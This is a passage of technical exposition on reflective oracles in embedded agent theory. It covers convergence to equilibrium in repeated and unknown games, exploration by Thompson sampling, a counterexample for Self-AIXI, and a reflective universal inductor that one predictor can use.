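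This satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so for every ε above 0, play almost surely eventually stays within ε of an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. Bayesian players have no reason of their own to randomise, but each learns to predict the other so well that the two actions become equally good, and the oracle then breaks the tie at random.

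The players reach the equilibrium by learning and need not start near it. A player who has seen an opponent choose rock in most games of rock-paper-scissors will choose paper, whatever the equilibrium strategy is. All the players must still share one reflective oracle.

### Learning in an unknown game

Best replies may not lead to equilibrium if the players don't know the rules or payoffs. A player who believes that any change of habit will bring disaster never tests this belief, even if it is false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that for any game of this kind and any deterministic strategies, there are beliefs that make each of those strategies a best reply and that the players' experience never contradicts.

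Leike and colleagues, and later Wyeth and colleagues, therefore use Thompson sampling, which forces players to explore. A player draws an environment at random from their current beliefs, acts as if it were the true one, then updates and draws again. The player keeps each draw until the total weight of all remaining rounds falls to a small fraction of what it was at the time of the draw. If each round has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, this takes 7 rounds for a fraction of 1/2 and 44 rounds for 1/100. The fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so later draws last longer.

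The possible environments now include every combination of game and opponents that a machine with the oracle can compute. Players do not need to know at first that other players exist. The oracle therefore needs separate types for actions and observations. The weights must also sum to 1, because otherwise a draw might never finish.

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| What each player knows | Their own payoffs and everyone's past actions | Their own past actions, observations and rewards |
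| How each player acts | Plays a best reply to all their beliefs | Plays a best reply to one environment drawn from their beliefs |
| What converges | Play almost surely becomes and stays close to an approximate equilibrium | The probability that each player is using an approximate best reply approaches 1 |

The result for unknown games covers every computable game, not only repeated ones. We can make the players' strategies limit computable by choosing a limit-computable oracle.

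### Predicting one's own actions

An agent can also apply this kind of prediction to itself. AIXI plans by working out the best action for every possible future. Catt and colleagues (2023) proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that replaces most of this planning with predictions of its own later behaviour. It chooses the action with the highest expected value, assuming its later actions will follow those predictions. Their analysis assumed that the agent belonged to the class of strategies it considered, and Wyeth and colleagues show that reflective oracles provide such a class. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, for some choices of prior and environment, Self-AIXI never converges to the best reply to its own beliefs, even though those beliefs contain a grain of truth. The counterexample uses an untested belief like the fear of disaster described above. An agent that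 plans further ahead as time passes avoids this failure.

### An oracle for a single predictor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also proposes a different oracle, because completion lets machines that never halt influence the predictor's forecasts. Suppose the mixture gives weight 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to a machine that loops forever without outputting a bit. If the oracle completes its output as an endless series of 1s, the forecast that the first bit is 1 becomes 3/4. After a first 1, the forecast for another rises to 5/6.

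The alternative is a reflective universal inductor, a mixture ρ of all the machines that can query an oracle about ρ. A query specifies a history, a bit and a threshold, and the oracle reports whether ρ's forecast for that bit is above the threshold. If the forecast equals the threshold, the oracle may again randomise. Runs that never halt add no probability to ρ. In the example, ρ gives each value of the first bit probability 1/4, leaving probability 1/2 that no bit ever appears. Once a bit appears, the looping machine is ruled out, and the forecast for each value of the next bit is 1/2.

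Such an oracle exists for every suitable prior, but only if the machines limit their oracle calls. Before making any calls for a given output bit, a machine must compute the maximum number it will make. This limit ensures that output probabilities vary continuously with the oracle's answers. It excludes machines like V, which repeats a query until it receives the answer 1, so its output probability can jump. A reflective oracle can compensate for the jump through its choice of cutoff, but the inductor gives no weight to runs that never end.

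This limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, which can take infinitely many calls. Agents that use the inductor can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, and with some error, but over time they can plan further ahead and reduce the error. These agents must also share the same prior, because the oracle answers questions about only one mixture. A reflective oracle supports agents with different priors.

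For prediction alone, the arbitrary completions do little harm. The convergence and loss guarantees still hold if the true environment keeps producing output. If the bits in the example come from the fair coin, the first 0 rules out the endless series of 1s.

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can use either oracle. Unlike earlier oracle agents, they predict their own actions and their observations with a single mixture, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Two copies can therefore cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect. This difference comes from how the agents evaluate actions, not from the oracle.

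The new oracle may not remove the problem of choice either. It is not known whether a given prior determines only one reflective universal inductor, so agents with the same prior might still make different forecasts if they used different oracles.
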